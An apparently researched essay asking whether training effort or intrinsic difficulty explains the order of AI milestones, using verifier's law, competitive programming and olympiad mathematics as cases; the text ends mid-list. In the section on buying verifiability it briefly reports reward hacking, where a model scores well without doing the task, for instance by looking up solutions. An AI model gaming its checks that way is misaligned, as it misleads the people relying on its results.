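# Whether Focused Training Effort or Intrinsic Difficulty Sets the Order of AI Milestones

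## What effort and difficulty mean, and why they are hard to separate

An AI milestone is a specified level of performance on a specified task, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems have reached these milestones in an order that has little to do with what people find hard. Language models reached gold-medal level in mathematics and programming contests before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen. Ordinary office work has lagged too. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, contrasted the Olympiad medals in her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* with scheduling a child's summer camps, a task that takes patience but no great intellect and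 that current training methods handle badly.

One explanation for the order of AI milestones is effort. AI companies put much more data, computing power and staff into mathematics and code than into kitchen work, and if they had done the reverse, kitchen work might have come first. The other explanation is difficulty. Some tasks need far more work than others with existing methods, so extra money would have changed the dates of the milestones but not their order. Both explanations can be true, and the disagreement is mostly about how much each one explains.

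The question predates modern AI. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, the economist Richard Nelson (2002) asked why computing and parts of medicine had advanced so quickly while teaching had barely improved in a century. He thought unequal resources were only part of the answer, and spent most of the essay on why the same resources produce much more progress in some fields than in others.

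### How a language model acquires an ability

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token a little more likely. Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* describes this as a kind of imitation learning, since it pushes the model towards the patterns of the mostly human-written text. The model picks up, to some degree, whatever people wrote about a great deal.

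In a later stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever the model did in the successful attempts. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) identified this as the major new training stage of that year. He observed that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate steps without being shown how.

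Models practice in training environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check. Chris Barber and JS Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the start-ups that build these environments, give examples. One is a software project with a known bug, where the check runs the project's tests. Another is a copy of a spreadsheet program, where the model must build a table of revenue by region and the check compares it with a reference solution.

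Training on one kind of task sometimes improves performance on another, an effect known as transfer. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which could work out where a photograph was taken by zooming in on the image and reasoning about what it saw, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do that. Transfer makes effort harder to count, because the effort behind an ability may have gone into training for a different task.

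### Two links and a circular argument

Focused effort here means the data, computing power, training environments and staff time that a developer devotes to one domain. The claim that "incentives explain the order" combines two claims, that incentives direct effort and that effort produces progress. Either can hold without the other, as Nelson's medical examples show. Drug companies saw little profit in certain tropical diseases, public money was also scarce, and little progress followed. In that case, the lack of incentive to direct effort at the problem explains the outcome. But by 2002 medicine had cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer and none for breast or prostate cancer, although anyone who found one would have earned a fortune. For breast and prostate cancer, the incentive was present but the link between effort and progress was weak.

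For AI the first link has good support. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs look very heavily at what is valuable and what is quantifiable. Karpathy (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, summed up the uneven abilities of language models as some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". He also said that many people took the large improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for general progress, when somebody at OpenAI had decided to add a huge quantity of chess data to the pretraining text. Karpathy was repeating something he had read online, and GPT-4 also differed from its predecessor in other ways, so we cannot infer from the story how much of the gain came from the chess data.

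Intrinsic difficulty is the amount of effort a task would need with the methods of its time, regardless of who worked on it. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a simple formal version, in which a problem is completely solved once people have spent a threshold *D* of resources on it, and not at all before. *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how*, a set of lecture slides on Nelson's theme, divides difficulty into weak underlying science, missing component technologies and, with a question mark, "innate difficulties". A new method can remove the first two, so difficulty depends on when a task is attempted, and the same task may be hard in 2020 and easy in 2026.

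*D* cannot be observed until the problem is solved, so people tend to infer it from the date of success. This makes the argument circular. For example, they explain that household robots came late because housework is hard, but their evidence that housework is hard is that the robots came late. Such an explanation would fit any order of milestones. To be informative, it needs evidence of difficulty that does not depend on the date of success.

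Forecasts made beforehand are one such sign. If specialists said in advance that a task would take decades, they cannot have inferred its difficulty from the outcome. But forecasters usually have some guess about future budgets in mind, so their dates already reflect both effort and difficulty. They may also judge a task's difficulty by how hard people find it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on office workers in which the tasks AI could automate did not line up with the tasks people found easy. In the paper's own example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the average of human experts on a mathematics test and one below the human average on a test of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored half a standard deviation above the human average on the same puzzles.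 Someone who had concluded from the first pair of scores that visual puzzles were intrinsically hard for language models would have been wrong within one generation.

Effort spent per unit of progress is better evidence of difficulty, when it is available. Under the threshold model, a problem that remains unsolved after a given amount of work must need more than that amount. Suppose a problem might need anything from 10 to 10,000 units of work, with each doubling in that range equally likely to contain the answer. The median estimate is then about 316 units. After 1,000 units without success, the range narrows to between 1,000 and 10,000, and the median rises tenfold, to about 3,160. This inference requires knowing how much was spent, but AI labs seldom publish spending by domain, and Barber and Denain describe the market for training environments as largely hidden.

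The most direct evidence comes from an ablation, a comparison of two versions of a system that differ in one ingredient. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, comes close to providing one. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, GPT-4o, and that the largest gains came in domains with checkable answers. That is decent evidence for the second link. But Barber and Denain note that o1's reinforcement learning used mathematics and coding problems. OpenAI targeted domains where answers were easy to check, and the gains were largest there, so the result doesn't show whether the targeting or the ease of checking mattered more.

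### Verifier's law

Verifiability is how quickly, cheaply and reliably someone can check an answer. The best-known explanation of why it matters is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei notes that many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet does people any good.

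Verifier's law, as Wei states it, has two parts. The easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and Wei calls the relation proportional. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei spells out verifiability as five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds.
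3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

The speed of learning explains the law. When all five properties hold, a model can make many small corrections, each carrying a lot of information. Wei thinks this is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

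Karpathy's short post *Verifiability* (November 2025) gives a more compact version. A model can practise a task if the environment is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (some automatic process can score each attempt). The last two criteria largely overlap with Wei's list. Karpathy adds resettability, which is important for physical work because some mistakes, such as breaking a plate, can't be undone. A task that fails the criteria has to improve through generalisation from other training, which may not happen, or through weaker means such as imitation. For that reason, he expects slower progress on creative and strategic work, and on tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

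Nelson had reached a similar conclusion two decades earlier. He thought the deeper reason some fields advance is that people in them can run well-defined experiments and get clear, reliable feedback. Ships' surgeons learned that limes prevent scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins, because the treatment was easy to specify and the result was obvious. A new teaching method may take years to show its effects, and even if it works in one school, it may fail in another.

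As a law, though, Wei's claim is weaker than it sounds. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. He also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore contains almost no unverifiable tasks, so it cannot show that AI would have solved such tasks more slowly. The claim also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so if a verifiable task goes unsolved for twenty years, a defender of the law can always reply that it was not yet possible.

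Difficulty also limits what a model can learn from training, even with a perfect checker. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task and favour the better ones, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has about a 12 percent chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, the chance is about one in 8,000. When success is this rare, developers have to find easier problems that lead up to the hard one, or begin with a stronger model.

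### How far money can buy verifiability

Verifier's law is not purely a theory of difficulty because, as Wei points out, people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. A contest math problem becomes trivial to check once somebody has written the answer key. Reading code for errors is tedious, but a good set of test cases will do most of the checking in seconds.

Such preparation has a market price. Barber and Denain's interviewees said most training tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. SemiAnalysis reports that a replica of a website for models to practise on often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies whose products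 teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. There were no automatic checks for this kind of office work until someone paid for them.

Karpathy goes further and says that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. For writing, he imagines a council of language models acting as judges. That may well work up to a point, but checks that developers have to pay to create are often worse than those that come with the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking as a leading worry, in which a model scores well without doing the task, for instance by looking up the solution. One researcher complained that many solutions pass a program's tests but only some are well designed. Spending more also can't make the effects of the bison diet appear within days.

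Difficulty in checking the results is only part of what makes a task hard for a machine. Toner describes a colleague who manages grants through several clumsy university portals, with guidance documents that are partly out of date and exceptions that depend on knowing whom to call. Nobody can paste that whole situation into a model as they would a code base. Toner also includes physical work and settings where an opponent is trying to make the system fail.

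It seems best to split verifiability between the two explanations. The work needed to build a reliable check is part of a task's difficulty, and whether anyone has done that work is a matter of effort. Karpathy was talking only about effort when he remarked that labs have probably left out many checkable environments because the skills were not useful enough.

### A toy model

Some invented numbers show how effort, difficulty and transfer interact. Let

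time to milestone = work required / effective effort per year.

Suppose task A requires 100 units of work and task B requires 300. With 10 units of effort a year on each, A takes 10 years and B takes 30, so the order follows difficulty. If effort on B rises to 40 units a year while effort on A stays the same, B takes 7.5 years and is finished before A, so the order follows effort.

When effort on one task also helps another, heavy work on a hard task can cause an easier, related task to be solved first. If half of the effort on each task transfers to the other, A receives its own 10 units plus 20 from B, for a total of 30, and is solved in 3.3 years. B receives 40 plus 5 and is solved in 6.7 years. Both are solved sooner than before, and A is first again, although developers still put four times as much effort into B. With these numbers, A comes first whenever more than one eleventh of the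 effort transfers.

The model leaves out growing budgets and improving methods, among other things, but it shows why we can learn little about effort or difficulty from a date alone. A task solved after ten years may have needed 100 units of effort at 10 a year, or 400 units at 40 a year.

### Why effort and ease go together

So far we have treated effort as an arbitrary number, but developers choose where to work, and they prefer tasks they expect to succeed at. Economists found the same problem when they studied invention. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, argued that the prospect of profit strongly motivates inventors, and that the state of scientific knowledge affects what an invention costs and therefore whether it is profitable. This implies that easier inventions attract more investment. Jacob Schmookler argued in 1966 that, given the state of science, industries could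 obtain inventions at the same price, so demand determines where they appear. Nathan Rosenberg, in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974), replied that inventions are not equally possible in all industries, because the relevant sciences have developed unequally.

The toy model shows how such choices affect the evidence. If developers have 20 units a year and divide them in inverse proportion to the work each task requires, A gets 15 and B gets 5. Without transfer, A takes 6.7 years and B takes 60, a ninefold difference, although B requires only three times as much work. An observer who saw only the budgets and the dates might attribute the whole difference to money. Money did account for a factor of three, but A received more of it because A was easier.

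Within a single training run, developers also prefer tasks that the model already solves occasionally. They are wary of tasks it never solves, which may be impossible, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. Training effort therefore concentrates on problems the model can almost solve, and effort and success will be correlated partly for that reason.

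Sorting milestones by effort and by timing gives four combinations. "Early" and "late" have to be relative to an independent expectation, such as a forecast, or the argument becomes circular again.

| | Early success | Late success, or none yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Much focused effort** | Fits both explanations, unless there were signs beforehand that the task was hard | Points to difficulty |
| **Little focused effort** | Points to an easy task or to transfer | Fits both explanations |

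Nelson's example of tropical diseases belongs in the bottom right, where neglect and difficulty are hard to tell apart. His example of breast cancer belongs in the top right, and o3's skill at working out where photographs were taken belongs in the bottom left. Most of the celebrated AI results are in the top left, which is the hardest to interpret because developers chose those tasks partly for their promise. Rosenberg concluded that studying failure is essential to learning what the supply side contributes to invention. The same is true of AI, where the failures that matter most are those that followed heavy spending.

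## Competitive programming

Competitive programming is an unusually well-documented case of heavy effort followed by fast success, because OpenAI and the chip maker NVIDIA have both published how much individual stages of their work contributed. In a contest, people write short programs that solve mathematical puzzles within strict limits on running time. In one puzzle described in *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), contestants are given two strings of zeros and ones, each up to a million characters long, and must find the smallest number of characters to change in the shorter string so that it appears somewhere inside the longer one. The obvious program tries every position in turn, which can take 250 billion comparisons, and the time limit is three seconds. To finish in time, a contestant has to notice that the comparisons together form a convolution, which the fast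 Fourier transform computes quickly.

### Rules, judges and archives

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students compete alone and have five hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth 100 points, split among subtasks with different input limits, so a slow or incomplete program can still earn points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives each team of three university students one computer and five hours to solve 10 to 13 problems. A team gets credit for a problem only if its program passes every test, and only four teams won gold at the 2025 finals.

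Codeforces, a website, holds frequent contests and gives its participants ratings similar to chess ratings. If competitors A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A finishes ahead of B is about

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

With a lead of 400 points, A should finish ahead about ten times out of eleven.

In all these contests, software called a judge runs each submission on hidden tests and returns a verdict with no human involved. Good tests take a lot of work to write. For *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and M-A-P, 67 experienced competitors wrote inputs designed to break wrong programs, and the team checked the tests against more than 30,000 human solutions. The team did this because some older collections let faulty programs pass and even rejected correct ones.

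Contest organisers had been doing such work for decades before AI developers had a use for it. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes how NVIDIA gathered 22,000 past problems from 16 families of contests and from online platforms, and packaged each with its tests and reference solutions. At the $200 to $2,000 per training task that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted, a collection of that size would cost between $4.4 million and $44 million. A large AI company could afford that, so the archive's availability from the start probably mattered more than the money it saved. Competitive programming already met most of the conditions of Wei's verifier's law when the first language models attempted it.

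### AlphaCode and OpenAI's comparison

The early systems, Google DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) and AlphaCode 2 (2023), generated up to a million programs per problem, then chose ten to submit using a procedure that engineers designed by hand. AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems as AlphaCode and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared such hand-built procedures with strategies that a model learns for itself. The first system was o1, which OpenAI had trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering and to run its own code. OpenAI then made a specialist version, o1-ioi, by continuing the reinforcement learning with an emphasis on difficult programming problems and adding a hand-built procedure for choosing among the model's answers. The third system was o3, o1's general-purpose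 successor, which did not use that procedure. OpenAI estimated the systems' ratings by simulating 12 Codeforces contests held after the models' training data ended.

| System | Codeforces rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training | 808 | |
| o1-preview, an early version of o1 | 1258 | 450 |
| o1 | 1673 | 415 |
| o1-ioi: o1 with extra coding training | 1807 | 134 |
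| o1-ioi with a filter on public tests | 2092 | 285 |
| o1-ioi with the full hand-built strategy | 2214 | 122 |
| o3, without the hand-built strategy | 2724 | 510 |

Specialisation added 541 points over o1, but only 134 of them came from further training. More than half came from a simple filter that discarded any program that failed the problem's public tests. The earlier rise from GPT-4o to o1 was 865 points, larger than the whole gain from specialisation, and came before OpenAI did any special work for the IOI.

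The full strategy, in the form that OpenAI used at the IOI, had six steps:

1. The engineers divided each problem into its subtasks and gave the model a separate prompt for each.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs per subtask.
3. It also wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. The system kept an input if at least 75 percent of the checkers accepted it, and collected 256 of them.
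4. The system ran every program on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs into one cluster. Members of a cluster are probably versions of the same solution, so submitting many of them would waste attempts.
5. It ranked the clusters. Each program's score combined a learned estimate of its quality with deductions for errors on the generated inputs and for failing public tests. A cluster received the average score of its members, minus a penalty for every submission already made from it. The engineers tuned the weights on IOI problems from earlier years.
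6. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in rotation from the hardest down. Once it had solved an easy subtask, it could discard programs for harder ones that disagreed with the known solution on the easy inputs.

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI under the contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty randomly chosen submissions per problem would have averaged 156 points, so the selection strategy added 57. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi had already written enough correct programs for a gold medal, but its selection strategy could not identify them within 50 submissions. Training had used a perfect check of whether programs were correct, but the contest allowed only 50 such checks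 per problem.

o3 was much better at this. On the same problems it scored 395.64 within the 50-submission limit, from about 1,000 programs per problem. The selection rule was crude: OpenAI submitted the 50 programs on which o3 had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had picked up a habit of its own for problems where an answer is hard to check. It wrote a second program, slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs.

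### Whether general training beat focused effort

The next general model, o3, scored 510 points higher than the specially engineered system without using any special engineering, but this doesn't quite show that the engineering was wasted. OpenAI gave o3 significantly more training compute than o1, so the 134-point gain from extra coding training and the 510-point gain from o3 took very different amounts of compute. The o3 that attempted the IOI problems was also a later version than the one rated 2724, and had more recent training data.

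o3 earned its Codeforces rating by making many attempts at each problem. According to an appendix to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, o3 produced 1,162 programs per problem, a learned scoring function ranked them, and OpenAI allowed ten submissions. For one problem with a difficulty rating of 2300, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten programs drawn at random would have included a correct one about 5 percent of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct one first.

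Although o3 is a general-purpose model, OpenAI also put focused effort, by any ordinary standard, into its programming ability. During training, the company tracked the model's progress on mostly second-division Codeforces problems, and it built the harder first-division test once those results were very strong. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion, helped prepare data for the project.

OpenAI's results are good evidence that learned strategies overtook hand-designed ones, but they don't show how much of o3's skill came from practice on code. Comparing o3 with a second version given the same amount of reinforcement learning, but without programming problems, would help show this. OpenAI published no such comparison.

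Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA came closer to an ablation by putting a small and a large model through similar specialist training and measuring each stage. The small model, Nano, has 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the large one, Ultra, has 550 billion. Both first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Only Nano then went through reinforcement learning, which would have cost too much for Ultra. The last stage, a procedure called GenCorrect, runs for five rounds while the model is answering. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs, the system submits ten dissimilar ones, and the model receives their scores before trying again.

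| Score on the 2025 IOI problems (gold: 438.3 of 600) | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Before specialisation, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
| After supervised fine-tuning, one attempt | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 | not tried |
| With GenCorrect, 50 submissions | 468 | 502 |

Fine-tuning raised the small model, Nano, by 150 points and the large one, Ultra, by 31, although Ultra also had much less of it. After its specialist training, Nano slightly outscored an unspecialised model with 18 times as many parameters. Focused effort can evidently substitute for general ability, and it adds less when the general model is already strong. Ultra had already gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so its starting point also reflected some focused effort.

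Nano's improvement also depended on another developer's work, because the 1.2 million solutions it imitated came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger Chinese model. When NVIDIA skipped the imitation and applied reinforcement learning directly to Nano, its score rose only from 21.7 to 24.9 percent of the available points in 30 training steps. Specialising a small model takes little effort once a better model exists to copy, but that effort is not a measure of how much it originally took to develop the ability.

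The GenCorrect results are also relevant to verifiability. On IOI problems, where the judge reports a score for each subtask, both models kept improving over the five rounds. On ICPC problems, where the judge reports only success or failure, Ultra went from 9.0 to 9.6 problems out of 12 in two rounds and then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suspect that a pass or fail result alone gives a model too little information to improve further. That fits Wei's view that graded rewards make learning easier, although the two contests differ in other respects.

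### The objection from the hardest problems

In June 2025, four months after OpenAI's paper, Zheng and colleagues, including medallists from international contests, disputed reports that language models had overtaken elite programmers. They collected 584 problems, each before its solutions appeared online. They counted a problem as hard if its rating was above 3000, meaning that even a contestant rated 3000 would probably fail to solve it.

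Every model Zheng and colleagues tested scored zero on the hard problems. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 53.5 percent of the medium problems and 83.1 percent of the easy ones, for an overall rating of 2116. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini, but with access to a terminal and several attempts per problem. Zheng and colleagues found that allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the same model's rating at a lower reasoning setting from 1793 to 2334, and they guessed that tools accounted for most of the remaining gap.

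The medallists also compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in implementing it. Models generally did well when a problem required a known technique and badly when it depended on one original observation. Longer reasoning helped least with the second kind of problem, and the group wondered whether this was a limit of the method or a threshold that better models would cross.

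The zeros are less damning than they look, because they come from single attempts without tools. In OpenAI's table of results, o3 solved three of 22 Codeforces problems rated above 3000, but only about one in 80 of its programs for those 22 problems was correct. With a single attempt at each problem, o3 would most likely have scored zero too.

Partial credit and repeated submissions are enough for a system to win a medal, even gold, while solving almost none of the hardest problems. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), from the same month, found o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at medal level on past IOI and ICPC problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a small NVIDIA model that scored 439.28 on the 2025 IOI, just enough for gold, and solved 10 of the 12 ICPC problems. The same model solved between 0 and 2.2 percent of the problems in the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro.

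Later models score much higher on LiveCodeBench Pro overall. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 solved 83.8 percent of the problems in single attempts. That figure combines all three difficulty tiers, so recent contests provide better evidence of how models perform on the hard problems.

### Contest results in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI returned to the IOI in 2025 and placed sixth against 330 human contestants, rising from the 49th to the 98th percentile in a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at that year's ICPC finals in the five hours allowed. The best human team solved 11. GPT-5, a general model, produced eleven of OpenAI's solutions, and an experimental model needed nine submissions to solve the last problem, which no human team solved.

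A human still won one important contest in 2025. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds annual finals with an algorithm division, which calls for exact algorithms, and a heuristic division, where contestants find the best solution they can to an open-ended problem. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's model in the heuristic division by about 9.5 percent, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. OpenAI's models weren't good enough for the algorithm division.

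A year later OpenAI won both the heuristic and algorithm divisions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the system won the heuristic division by a wide margin, although the organisers had picked a problem meant to favour people. In the algorithm division it solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists could solve. One problem took it about three hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes Minaiev describing the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a little added software to spend more computation on each problem. He said that OpenAI couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

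OpenAI has stressed that it didn't train these systems for each contest. That may well be true, and it would rule out some kinds of specialisation, but OpenAI could still have trained them heavily on contest problems in general.

Developers also still use specialist pipelines. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people with an agent that ran several general models made by other developers. In August 2026, NVIDIA ran a specialised version of Ultra on the new IOI problems during the contest, with the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. It scored 535.4. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reported that the best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. The threshold for gold was 361.12. NVIDIA's run was unofficial and used up to 760 GB300 processors at once.

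For the live run, NVIDIA changed the last round of GenCorrect to generate 1,000 programs per problem and rank them by running them on tests. In five later runs, the standard procedure averaged 521.7, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The special last round may have added about 14 points, but that is well within the variation between runs.

*冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), published in November on the Chinese portal 网易, describes a small test on a five-day-old Codeforces problem. Only one of 519 contestants had solved it, the winner of the round, with ten minutes left. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced a solution in 12 and a half minutes and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 15 and a half, and both solutions agreed with a brute-force program on every small case the testers tried. Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools in this test, returned no solution. It stopped after writing a command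 to check its own guess by brute force, a method of checking similar to one o3 had learned. The problem is a two-player game, and solving it depends on spotting a simple rule for who wins, the kind of insight that models lacked in 2025.

One puzzle is a tiny sample, but the AtCoder finals support the same conclusion. AI systems took little more than a year to overcome what looked in mid-2025 like a possible limit of the method. Programming is therefore better evidence for the role of effort than most early successes, because experts had identified the hard part beforehand. However, the methods also improved over the same period, and OpenAI hasn't said what it spent.

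### From contests to software work

Contest ratings predicted fairly well which of OpenAI's early reasoning models would be better at repairing real software. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also reports results on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to write patches for 500 real software issues that people had checked for fairness. o1-preview solved 8.1 percentage points more of them than GPT-4o, o1 solved 8.6 points more than o1-preview, and o3 solved 22.8 points more than o1. Each gain was about two percentage points per 100-point increase in Codeforces rating.

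Such a regular pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't show that contest practice improved software repair. OpenAI may have trained each model harder on everything, including software repair. A software repair result for o1-ioi would have been stronger evidence, since that model had extra practice specifically on contest problems, but OpenAI didn't report one.

The pattern was also weaker on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 larger, multi-file projects that use common web frameworks. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose by 10 percentage points from GPT-4o to o1-preview, but by only 3 from o1-preview to o1, which reached 63.9 percent. On Codeforces, the two gains had been about equal.

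HackerRank Astra provides no public tests, so OpenAI couldn't use its hand-built tactics there. Those tactics accounted for 407 of the 541 rating points between the specialist model and o1. They relied on sample tests, an exact definition of valid input, and permission to submit several answers. A programmer working from a customer's vague request usually has none of these.

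## Olympiad mathematics

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students from more than 100 countries get three problems and four and a half hours on each of two days. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Contestants earn points by writing proofs, sometimes several pages long. Human markers read these proofs step by step, whereas in programming contests software checks each submission within seconds.

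A question with a final answer is much easier to mark than a proof. If the question is to find the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, a program only has to compare the reply with 10,000. An olympiad problem would instead require a proof that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². Checking the first thousand cases would provide good evidence but wouldn't prove it. The marker must decide whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and the argument may take an unexpected route.

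The difficulty of grading proofs automatically is a serious problem for training. A developer could ask a language model to grade them, but it might give full marks to a persuasive argument with a hidden gap. One solution is to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where a program can check every step almost perfectly. But mathematicians have written almost all their proofs in ordinary language, so a model has few formal proofs to learn from. A model that works in ordinary language has centuries of mathematics to imitate but no reliable automatic grader. Google DeepMind used a formal language in 2024 and narrowly missed gold. A year later, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold with proofs in ordinary language.

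### What forecasters expected

We have unusually good records of how hard people thought these milestones were. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group released MATH, a collection of contest problems with short final answers. The best model scored 6.9 percent. Steinhardt then paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on MATH and three other tests in June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

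| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, contest mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to reach 52 percent until 2025, and even that had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly fast. Someone had told his group that the test was pointless because it was far too hard for models. The average forecaster stood to win only about $20 per question, so some may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which gave roughly a three-in-four chance that the best score would still be below 50.3 percent in 2026.

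The 2022 score came from Minerva, which Google made by further training its general language model, PaLM, on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics. PaLM had scored 8.8 percent. Minerva scored 33.6 percent with one answer per problem and 50.3 percent when Google sampled many answers and took the most common one. The comparison is close to an ablation and shows a large gain from focused effort. It also suggests that the forecasters had overestimated the remaining work, since one project nearly closed a gap they expected to take four years to close.

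Olympiad proofs looked much harder. In late 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) as a test of their disagreement over the pace of AI progress. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance of an AI gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction-market page, quotes Christiano as saying he started below 4 percent and raised his estimate after looking at real problems and medal thresholds. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave a 4 percent chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. The forecasting site Metaculus also gave about 8 percent for gold by 2025, with a median date of 2039.

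Another bet from that period treated olympiad gold and housework as comparable signs of fast progress. The conditions listed in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* include IMO gold and a robot that can reliably wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed, both by the end of 2025. AI met only the first of these two conditions in time.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

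Google DeepMind began with geometry, which had long been the most mechanical part of the olympiad. Its AlphaGeometry system, published in January 2024, combined a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules to a diagram until it can deduce nothing more. Many problems can't be solved from the original diagram alone. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to add the midpoint of the third side. Since there are infinitely many possible points and lines to add, the language model suggested one, the engine ran again, and the two alternated until they found a proof.

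Human examples were scarce, so Google DeepMind made synthetic ones. It generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce what was true of each, and traced every result back to the parts of the diagram its proof needed. If a proof used a point that was not in the statement of the result, that point became an example of a helpful addition. The process produced about 100 million theorems with proofs.

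AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems, compared with an average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. Its symbolic deduction engine solved 14 alone, and 15 when GPT-4 suggested extra points and lines to add to the diagrams. The specially trained language model therefore accounted for ten or eleven of the 25 solutions, depending on the baseline. The result was due partly to specialised training and partly to geometry being easy for machines.

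For the other subjects Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean. Its training and use had five stages:

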